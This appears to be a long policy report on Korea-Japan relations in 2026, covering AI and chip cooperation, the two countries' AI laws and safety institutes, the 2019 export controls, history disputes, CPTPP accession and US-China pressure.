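Officials also discuss technology in less prominent settings. Vice-ministers for communications held a 75-minute forum in Seoul on 27 February 2026, according to *Results of the Second Japan-Korea ICT Policy Forum* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The Korea Times reported in *Seoul, Tokyo deepen AI cooperation through digital administration* (2026) that the two city governments signed a digital cooperation agreement in April, and that 19 of their officials discussed in late August how to use AI in public administration.

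Korea's industry ministry and a regional bureau of Japan's METI brought together about 150 people from governments, companies and research institutes in Daegu on 23 October 2026, according to the Korean news site NewsTomato. This series of meetings has linked four Korean regions with three prefectures on Japan's west coast since 2000. In Daegu, a Korean robotics company described how it uses self-driving robots in factories, and a Korean technology centre, a Japanese machine maker and a Japanese university explored joint research on carbon-fibre materials. Such meetings can include the smaller companies that some participants at the chambers' Sendai meeting wanted to involve.

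### Defence

The defence ministers, Ahn Gyu-back of Korea and Shinjiro Koizumi of Japan, discussed AI in Seoul on 28 June 2026. *Korea, Japan defense chiefs agree to cooperate on AI* (Park, 2026) reported that the two countries would develop AI and other advanced technologies together for defence, but the joint statement it quotes promises only "continuing discussions on cooperating in cutting-edge technology sectors, including AI".

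The word "continuing" implies that the discussions had begun earlier. The statement doesn't specify a system to develop or a budget. Joint work could range from comparing how the two forces test AI software to building a shared system that tracks North Korean missiles. A shared system is plausible because the two countries already exchange some military information, but it would require them to share sensor data that each guards closely.

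The ministers were more specific about other subjects. They wanted to develop their joint maritime search and rescue exercises, which had resumed on 7 June after nine years, and to seek exchanges between their air forces' display teams. The statement did not mention the pact Japan wants on sharing military supplies. Lee had said earlier that month that the pact would be practical but emotionally difficult for Koreans to accept.

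The vice-ministers of defence met in Seoul on 8 September and discussed regional security and defence cooperation, including with the United States. *Vice Minister Ando's Participation in the Seoul Defense Dialogue (Overview)* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2026), a short Japanese account of the meeting, does not mention AI, though the subject may have come up as part of defence cooperation. The June agreement had not led to an announced project by then.

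### Two AI laws

Korea and Japan have each passed a general AI law meant to promote the industry. Korea's AI Basic Act also regulates companies, while Japan's AI Promotion Act mostly gives tasks to the government.

| | Korea: AI Basic Act | Japan: AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | In force since 22 January 2026 | Fully in force since 1 September 2025 |
| Main duties of companies | Tell users about AI; label generated content; manage risks in some systems | Cooperate with government policy; try to use AI actively |
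| Government powers | Inspect companies; order them to correct or stop a violation | Study cases of harm; give guidance and advice |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 30 million won | None |
| Late 2026 | In force, but the ministry promised not to fine companies for at least the first year | In force, with a national plan and guidelines adopted in December 2025 |

The Korean act's lightest duties apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. A provider must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and must label the output. Realistic fake images, voices and videos need a notice that people can clearly recognise.

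The act sets stricter duties for "high-impact" AI, which it defines as systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, energy, transport, hiring and loan decisions. A company that provides such a system has to plan for its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, arrange for people to supervise it and keep records of these measures. A company that is unsure whether its system counts as high-impact can ask the science ministry.

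Developers of the largest models also have to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and set up a way to respond to accidents. The government's decree sets the threshold for these duties at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, along with other conditions. This is probably above anything Korean or Japanese companies have trained, so the duties will mainly concern American developers for now.

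The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $22,000, and it applies to only a few offences. A company risks a fine if it doesn't tell users about AI, doesn't appoint a required representative in Korea, or disobeys an order from the ministry. Before fining a company for a poor risk plan, the ministry has to order it to improve the plan. Large companies will probably worry more about an order, which can stop a service, than about the fine.

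Japan chose a lighter law because the government wanted more companies and people to use AI and feared that strict rules would discourage them. The act created a headquarters for AI policy, led by the prime minister and including the whole cabinet. The act also requires companies to cooperate with government measures, but sets no penalty if they don't. If an AI system violates people's rights, the government can investigate the case and advise those responsible. Officials have suggested that they could also publicly name companies that behave badly.

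Copyright, privacy, consumer and criminal law still apply to AI in Japan, and a medical AI product needs the same kind of approval as other medical software. The same is true in Korea, where the AI act adds to these laws. Comparing only the AI acts therefore exaggerates the difference between the two countries.

### A company working in both countries

A Korean startup might sell employers in Seoul and Osaka software that ranks job applications. Hiring is one of the listed fields in Korea, so the startup would have to find out whether its product is high-impact. If it is, the startup would need a risk plan, a way to explain the rankings, human supervision and records. It would also have to tell its customers that the product uses AI.

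In Osaka, the AI Promotion Act requires none of these documents. The government's guidelines recommend similar precautions, and a cautious Japanese employer may ask for them in the contract. The startup could therefore use its Korean paperwork as a selling point, but it would still have to translate the documents and check them against Japanese employment and privacy law.

A Japanese startup that enters Korea has the harder task, since it has to add notices and records it did not need at home. The Korean act covers business conducted abroad if it affects Korean users or the Korean market, so the startup can't avoid the law by running its service from Tokyo. But it probably won't have to appoint a representative in Korea, because the decree limits that duty to foreign companies with large revenues or about a million daily users in Korea.

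Korea's stricter rules could affect the startup pilots the chambers asked for. A joint pilot would be simpler to start in Japan, while one in Korea would test whether a product can meet the stricter rules. The two governments could reduce the extra work, without changing either law, by publishing a table that matches Korea's duties to the Japanese guidelines. Several of the ministries that would need to contribute took part in the October AI talks.

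The difference hardly affects trade in semiconductors. Both acts concern AI systems and the services built on them, and place no special duties on companies that only make memory or photoresist. SK hynix can sell HBM for a Japanese data centre without checking whether the customer will use it for high-impact AI.

For many AI companies, privacy law carries a far greater financial risk than the AI act. Korea's privacy regulator fined SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won in August 2025 after a leak of customer data, roughly 4,500 times the AI act's maximum fine. A company that wants to train a model on customer records from both countries has to satisfy both privacy laws before combining the records. The discussion of personal data that Lee announced in Andong could therefore help such companies more than trying to align the two AI acts.

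### The two AI safety institutes

Each government has an institute that studies how AI systems can cause harm and how to test them. Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within a public agency for information technology. Korea opened its own in November 2024 at a state-funded electronics research institute. Neither institute can regulate companies or stop them from releasing models.

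The institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026. Thirty researchers and engineers discussed AI security and ways to test models in different languages and cultures, according to 春夏冬, who cites the Japanese institute. The Korean team presented its work on red teaming models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. In red teaming, testers act as attackers to find a system's weaknesses.

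Language is a sensible subject for the two institutes. Developers train and test most leading models largely in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Korean or Japanese. A literal translation of an English test may miss the problem, because an insult or a fraudulent message that works in Seoul can look strange in Tokyo. Testers need native speakers to write realistic examples and judge the answers. If the two institutes compare their methods, they can find out whether a weakness affects one language or both.

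Korea and Japan had already worked together as founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Singapore led a joint exercise in which members tested models in ten languages, including Korean and Japanese, and found that safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English. A later exercise covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and risks such as fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

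The international exercises give Korea and Japan a common method and more languages to compare, but a bilateral project could go into more depth. For example, the institutes could test how customer-service AI agents from Korean and Japanese companies handle personal data, which few other members would have reason to study. The October workshop brought together the right people for such a project, though the institutes have not announced one.

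AI safety is also on the governments' own agenda, partly through the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Korea is not a G7 member, but it belongs to the group of countries that support the process. Both rounds of AI talks covered safety, though the Korean announcement of the first round used the word "governance", not "safety".

These were subjects for discussion, not commitments. The Japanese foreign ministry's announcement of the October talks did not mention a joint document on safety or connect the talks with the institutes' workshop two weeks earlier. At the next round, the governments could make that connection quite easily by asking the institutes to publish a joint test in Korean and Japanese. Both institutes have taken part in such work before, and neither government would have to change its law.

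## What could hold the cooperation back?

Political disputes between Korea and Japan can spread to trade, as they did in 2019, when Japan tightened export controls on chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. Korean factories kept running, and the two governments settled the trade dispute in 2023, but the wartime labour dispute behind it remains unresolved. Korean farmers have since delayed their country's application to join the CPTPP trade agreement. American export rules and trade with China also limit what the two countries can do together.

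### The 2019 export restrictions

In October and November 2018, Korea's Supreme Court ordered two Japanese companies, Nippon Steel (as it is now called) and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan says a 1965 agreement, under which it gave Korea $300 million in grants and $200 million in loans, settled all such claims. The court held that the agreement did not cover damages for forced labour under unlawful colonial rule.

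In July 2019 Japan tightened its controls on exports of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide to Korea. The economist Younghoon Kim (2024) describes this as a response to the ruling. Japan's government cited national security and denied retaliating, but its trade minister also mentioned the labour dispute when explaining the decision.

The controls still allowed exports, but from 4 July Japanese exporters had to apply for individual licences to send the three materials and related technology to Korea, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's notice *Additional restrictions added to METI's licensing policies and procedures*. Until then, one bulk licence could cover many shipments. On 2 August the Japanese cabinet also approved Korea's removal from "Group A", the countries with the easiest export procedures (EY, 2019). This spread the uncertainty to many other goods. Korea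 complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and announced that it would end an agreement on sharing military information.

| Material | Main use | Japan's share of Korean imports before | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Forming circuit patterns on chips | 92.9% | 84.9% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etching circuits on chips | 42.9% | 14.0% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | Flexible displays | Above 90% | Above 90% |

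The photoresist and hydrogen fluoride figures come from Daum's *S. Korea's materials and components reliance on Japan declined across the board* and compare the year to June 2019 with July 2020 to May 2021. The polyimide figure comes from The Asia Business Daily and covers only the first year of the controls.

Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to Korea fell at once, to 479 tons in July 2019, 83.7% less than in June, according to The Japan Times (2019). A year later, Korea's monthly imports of the chemical from Japan had fallen from $5.29 million to $680,000, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[One Year After Japan's Export Restrictions] No Major Damage Reported*. Korea's chip exports were then worth well over a thousand times as much. The controls alarmed Korean companies because a shortage of this cheap chemical could have stopped chip production.

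That did not happen, partly because Korean companies replaced some of the Japanese supply. Soulbrain doubled its planned production of high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride, and SK Materials, part of Chey Tae-won's group, learned to make the high-purity gas, according to ETNews. Japan also eased its restrictions on photoresist exports in December 2019. Japanese companies could again get a bulk licence covering three years of supplies to customers such as Samsung and SK hynix, Shilov (2019) reported in *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*.

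*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) found that Japan's controls sharply reduced its exports to Korea of hydrogen fluoride, but not of photoresist or polyimide. Korea bought more from Belgium, the United States and Taiwan instead. The paper also reports that Korean companies and the local subsidiaries of Japanese ones increased production in Korea. The controls therefore seem to have moved some work to Korea, the opposite of what a Japanese government would normally want.

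Korea became much less dependent on Japan for hydrogen fluoride, slightly less for photoresist, and barely less for polyimide. According to ETNews, its imports of photoresist and polyimide from Japan rose in absolute terms from 2019 to 2020 because its chip industry was booming.

Trade statistics probably exaggerate even the small change in photoresist, because they record the country a product comes from, not the nationality of its maker. Much of the photoresist that Korea bought from Belgium probably came from a venture there that Japan's JSR part-owned, and photoresist that Tokyo Ohka makes in Incheon does not count as an import. Factories outside Japan protect Korean chipmakers from Japanese export licensing, but less so if those factories still need ingredients or know-how from Japan.

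The controls hurt some Japanese companies too. Shares in two makers of hydrogen fluoride, Morita and Stella Chemifa, fell by 20% and 16% in the first weeks, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Disrupting Supply Chains*. Tokyo share prices were falling generally at the time, so the controls may explain only part of the drop. Makioka and Zhang found that Japan exported more hydrogen fluoride to the United States, and that its production of chip-related goods did not fall. Individual suppliers had reason to oppose new controls, but the Japanese economy as a whole suffered little.

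Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026), in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, concluded that companies mainly rearranged their supply chains and did not rush to spend more on research. They consider cooperation between companies important in limiting the damage. This supports the ties that business wants, since a chipmaker that already works closely with a supplier can more easily ask it to ship from another factory. But even a willing supplier in Japan cannot export without a licence when the law requires one.

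### The settlement of 2023

On 6 March 2023 the government of President Yoon Suk-yeol announced that a Korean public foundation would pay the workers and their families with donations from Korean companies. The Japanese companies would not have to contribute. Ten days later, Yoon met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo. Japan lifted the special controls on the three materials and Korea withdrew its complaint to the WTO. By July each country had put the other back on its list of trusted trading partners.

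Restoring the old licensing rules left both governments free to change them again. The supply chain arrangement of March 2026 would make a sudden measure more embarrassing for Japan, but would not rule one out.

The settlement was also one-sided, and it remained controversial in Korea as a result. Some victims refused the foundation's money because they wanted the companies to pay and apologise. From December 2023, the Supreme Court upheld further claims, so the foundation needed more donations. Lee Jae-myung, then leader of the opposition, attacked the settlement as humiliating, but as president he said in August 2025 that overturning it would be undesirable.

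Lee can keep his government's commitments but cannot end the lawsuits, because private citizens brought them and the courts decide them independently. A court-ordered sale of a Japanese company's assets in Korea would probably harm trade the most, and Japanese governments have repeatedly warned against one. More funding for the foundation would reduce this risk, but only where plaintiffs are willing to accept the money.

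### How to handle history

The speakers at the Tokyo meeting agreed that the two countries should keep talking, but they differed on how history affects the rest of the relationship. Akihisa Nagashima of Japan's governing party said that both sides should understand each other's positions and "face difficult issues sincerely", according to a translation of his remarks in しんぶん赤旗. The published excerpt gives no example of such an issue, so a Japanese conservative and a Korean plaintiff could both agree with what he said.

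Min Hong-cheol of Korea's governing party was more demanding. He made a future-oriented relationship conditional on facing the past squarely, so in his view cooperation depends partly on how Japan treats the past.

Akira Koike, a Communist, wanted a law to help the Korean former war criminals, whose treatment he called unjust discrimination. He also wanted the search for remains at the Chosei coal mine to continue.

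Lee Gyu-lee reported that Joo Ho-young called for calm on the hard issues and speed on the economy. That approach is practical because the two countries won't agree on the legality of colonial rule any time soon, and projects that had to wait for a settlement of history would never start. A Korean startup looking for customers in Osaka doesn't need that agreement.

Disputes over history could disrupt trade again, as they did in 2019. Companies had kept the two apart for decades, but a court ruling and a government decision linked them within nine months. Joo's approach works only while both governments choose to follow it. They have done so since 2023, through changes of leader in both countries, but they have not yet faced a new ruling that tested them as severely as those of 2018.

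The effort to recover and identify remains from the Chosei mine suggests that some historical issues can bring the countries together. It requires divers, DNA samples from families and some public money, but neither country has to change its view of colonial rule. Progress is slow, though, and an identification will give a family an answer but won't settle who was to blame.

### Dokdo or Takeshima

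Korea and Japan both claim a group of islets in the sea between them, which Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. Korea controls them and keeps a police guard there. It denies that there is a dispute, while Japan wants the International Court of Justice to decide. Neither government can give way without serious trouble at home. Japan's Shimane prefecture marks Takeshima Day every 22 February, and Korea protests each year when the Japanese government sends an official.

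Arguments about the islets can interrupt other cooperation, even though the islets have nothing to do with AI or chips. In the autumn of 2025, Japan called off the refuelling of Korean air force display planes at Naha, in Okinawa, because one of the team's aircraft had flown near the islets. Korea then put off a joint search and rescue exercise. Relations recovered within months. Korean display planes refuelled at Naha in January 2026, and the two navies held an exercise in June.

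This dispute was much smaller than the 2019 one, and both governments wanted to contain it. It still shows why defence is a risky area for starting joint work on AI. A military project stops when either government tells its defence ministry to withdraw, whereas a company can continue a packaging project while diplomats exchange protests.

### Korea and the CPTPP

If Korea joined the CPTPP, it would have a deeper trade agreement with Japan than RCEP, the large Asian pact they already share. The CPTPP's 12 members produce about 15% of the world's GDP, and all of them have to approve a new member.

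Joining the CPTPP would have little effect on chip tariffs, because a WTO agreement already removes tariffs on most semiconductors. The CPTPP's rules on data would matter more for AI. They generally protect data transfers across borders and stop governments from requiring companies to keep their servers in the country, with exceptions for legitimate public aims. A Korean company that trains its system on images from a Japanese factory could benefit, although privacy law would still apply to personal data.

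In June 2026 Korea seemed close to applying to join the CPTPP. According to *韓, 이달말 CPTPP 가입신청 발표 조율 중…수산물 규제는 별도* (이, 2026), Kyodo News reported that the government planned to announce an application at the end of the month and that Japan was expected to support it. The government did not make the announcement, and on 8 October President Lee ordered it not to apply that year.

The timing left Lee little choice but to decide whether Korea would apply to join the CPTPP in 2026. For members to consider Korea at their November ministerial conference, the government would have had to give notice of a public hearing by mid-October, his spokesperson explained in The Korea Times' *Lee orders Korea not apply for CPTPP membership this year* (2026). Lee ordered the government not to apply and wanted officials to keep talking to farmers and fishermen without a deadline.

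Lee still wants Korea to join the CPTPP eventually, and called entry "unavoidable" for a country that depends on trade (Korea Pro, *Lee Jae Myung calls CPTPP entry unavoidable*, 2026). But he does not expect a final agreement before his term ends in June 2030. His trade minister, Kim Jung-kwan, was more determined and promised a parliamentary audit that he would make sure Korea joined (Yi, *Korea unlikely to join CPTPP by 2030*, 2026). On 11 November Lee again promised to take farmers' views into account, this time "when deciding whether" to join (The Korea Times, *Lee vows to reflect farmers' voices in decision on CPTPP membership*, 2026).

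### Who gains and who loses

Korea's government published an estimate on 28 September of how joining the CPTPP would affect the economy. Ten years after joining, real GDP would be 0.38 percentage points higher than if Korea stayed out, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea's CPTPP review enters harder phase as domestic costs emerge* (2026). Spread over the decade, that is about 0.04 points of growth a year. The gain is small partly because Korea already has trade agreements with most of the members.

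| Sector | Projected change in annual production, average over 15 years |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Up by 6.3 to 6.7 trillion won |
| Agriculture | Down by 710 billion won |
| Fisheries | Down by 81.7 billion won |
| Forestry | Down by 60.6 billion won |

Manufacturing would gain more than seven times as much production as the other three sectors would lose. The government could in principle tax some of the gain and compensate farmers in full. But the figures measure production, not income or profit, and they don't show differences within each sector. A Korean company that competes with Japanese machine makers could lose from the agreement even if manufacturing as a whole gains.

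Farmers doubt that compensation would be enough. Their federation says the CPTPP removes more farm tariffs than Korea's existing agreements and makes exceptions harder to get, as Kwon (2026) reported in *Farmers Rally Against CPTPP Membership, Urging Food Security Considerations*. Chillies and avocados from Mexico, with which Korea has no trade agreement, could enter duty-free. Farmers also expect existing members to ask for more during the negotiations.

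In September, farming, livestock, fishery and forestry groups formed an emergency committee to oppose Korea's entry into the CPTPP. Ko (2026) reports in *Farm, fisheries groups launch task force to oppose CPTPP entry* that they fear for their livelihoods and for what they call quarantine sovereignty. Korea bans some fresh produce to protect its crops from pests. The CPTPP encourages members to limit such bans to the affected region of a country, so Korea might have to admit some fruit that it now bans.

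President Lee has promised compensation and described farming and fishing as vital to national security. *South Korea's CPTPP push exposes the cost* (John Lee, 2026) warns that this could make it harder for Korea to offer the concessions that CPTPP members will want. The president also wants exporters to help fund the compensation, but that plan faces legal obstacles. Korea's chipmakers could afford to contribute after their record profits of 2026, but they would gain less from lower tariffs than carmakers or steelmakers, since most of their products are already duty-free.

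### Japanese seafood

Korea bans seafood from eight Japanese prefectures because of the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima. One of them is Miyagi, whose capital, Sendai, hosted the chambers' meeting in August. Japan considers the ban unscientific and challenged it at the WTO, but lost on appeal in 2019, so no legal ruling requires Korea to reopen the market.

As a CPTPP member, Japan could demand an end to the ban in return for its approval. Kyodo reported in June that Japan would not make this a formal condition and would pursue the matter in separate talks, because relations were improving. Japan had already proposed regular meetings of officials on the safety of its seafood, according to the news agency Newspim.

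A Korean official quoted by 이 was less confident, warning that Japan might still object to Korea's entry if the seafood talks went badly. Separating the two subjects helps Korea to apply, but Japan still has a vote at the end. It also makes the timing awkward for Lee at home. If he reopens the market before Korea joins, opponents will say he did it to gain entry, and if he waits, Japanese fishing communities may press their government to refuse.

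### Distrust over data

A security problem can turn into a national dispute, as happened with Line, the messaging service that Naver and SoftBank run through their joint company, LY Corporation. In 2023 attackers got into LY's systems through a Naver affiliate's network, and LY lost about half a million items of personal data. In the spring of 2024, Japan's communications ministry twice told LY to strengthen its security and to review its capital ties with Naver.

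Korean politicians accused Japan of trying to push Naver out. Kishida told Yoon that the ministry was not demanding a sale of shares. LY reported in July 2024 that its owners had no plan to change their stakes in the short term. LY also promised to separate its systems from Naver's.

The ministry was responding to a real leak, and Korean regulators also fine companies heavily for poor security. But the case makes it harder to win support for sharing AI data. A Japanese hospital may ask whether a Korean partner can protect its records, while the Korean partner may wonder whether it could lose the business over one accident. Agreeing on clear liability rules before any data moves would help with both concerns. Cho Jeong-sik, the speaker of Korea's National Assembly, asked Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi to help Korean companies operate in Japan without difficulties when they met in November 2026,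 IANS reported.

### Pressure from the United States and China

Chipmakers in both countries rely on American technology, so the United States can restrict much of what they sell to China. It introduced broad controls on advanced chips and equipment in October 2022, and Korean memory exports to China suffered. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including stacks made in Korea. Japan introduced its own controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, after American pressure.

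These rules complicate joint work. If Samsung developed a packaging process in Yokohama with Japanese equipment makers and wanted to use it at a plant in China, it might need permission from Japan and the United States as well as Korea. Samsung and SK hynix both have large memory plants in China. Japan could therefore hurt a Korean company by following a new American rule, even if it had no quarrel with Korea.

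Makioka and Zhang found that Korea exported more chipmaking equipment to China after Japan's 2019 controls, possibly because Korean companies were moving production there. They are cautious about this explanation, and companies had other motives for investing in China. If it is correct, the dispute with Japan made Korean companies more exposed to the American controls that followed.

Korea and Japan also have different relations with China. In November 2025 Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. China discouraged travel to Japan and, in January 2026, banned exports of goods with possible military uses to Japanese military users. Lee visited Beijing that same week and avoided taking sides. A Korean government that wants stable trade with China will be wary of any economic project with Japan that looks like an alliance against China.

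Supporters of closer ties see the same pressure as a reason to cooperate. Both countries import critical minerals from China and could look for other sources together. They could also jointly ask Washington for exemptions or longer notice of new rules. This would work best where their interests match, such as in keeping existing plants supplied. Their interests may differ on sales of new equipment to China, because a restriction on one country's machines can give the other a chance to sell its own.

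### Changes of government

A change of government in Korea has undermined an agreement with Japan before. In December 2015 the governments of Park Geun-hye and Shinzo Abe announced a "final and irreversible" settlement over the Korean women whom the Japanese military had forced into sexual slavery. Japan paid 1 billion yen into a foundation for the survivors. Park's successor, Moon Jae-in, concluded that the agreement had ignored the victims' wishes, and his government announced the foundation's closure in November 2018, the same month as the Mitsubishi ruling.

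The 2023 settlement has fared better so far, because Lee kept it despite having criticised it. The main opposition party also wants continuity. Jeong Jeom-sik, floor leader of the People Power Party, told Japan's ambassador on 2 October 2026 that relations should not waver with each change of government or depend on individual issues, as 김민지 (2026) reported in *정점식, 日대사에 "한일관계, 정권 따라 흔들려선 안돼"*. He was glad that Lee had kept the previous government's course, and he proposed more visits among leaders of the main parties in Korea, Japan and the United States.

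This is useful evidence because an opposition politician could have attacked the president for being soft on Japan. But Jeong's party started the present policy when it was in power, so he risks little politically by supporting it. A harder test would come if Lee made a new concession, for example on seafood, and the opposition had to choose between good relations with Japan and the votes of fishing towns.

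The relationship's dependence on the two countries' leaders is a weakness, because Lee has to leave office in 2030 and Japan has had five prime ministers since the start of 2020. Cho, the Assembly's speaker, told his Japanese counterpart in November that relations were at their best, according to Japan's lower house. The day before, he had credited this to the two leaders. Lawmakers are trying to make the relationship less dependent on leaders. When the Japanese upper-house delegation visited Seoul in September, it agreed with the Assembly's deputy speaker that politics should not halt the friendly trend and that lawmakers should visit each other more often, according to the House of Councillors.

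Company contracts and routine work between ministries usually survive changes of leadership better than leaders' promises do. Most of the chambers' requests are small enough to carry out while Lee is president. Korea's entry into the CPTPP would probably take longer, and the economic community that Yul Sohn proposes for 2037 to 2045 would need the support of future Korean presidents.
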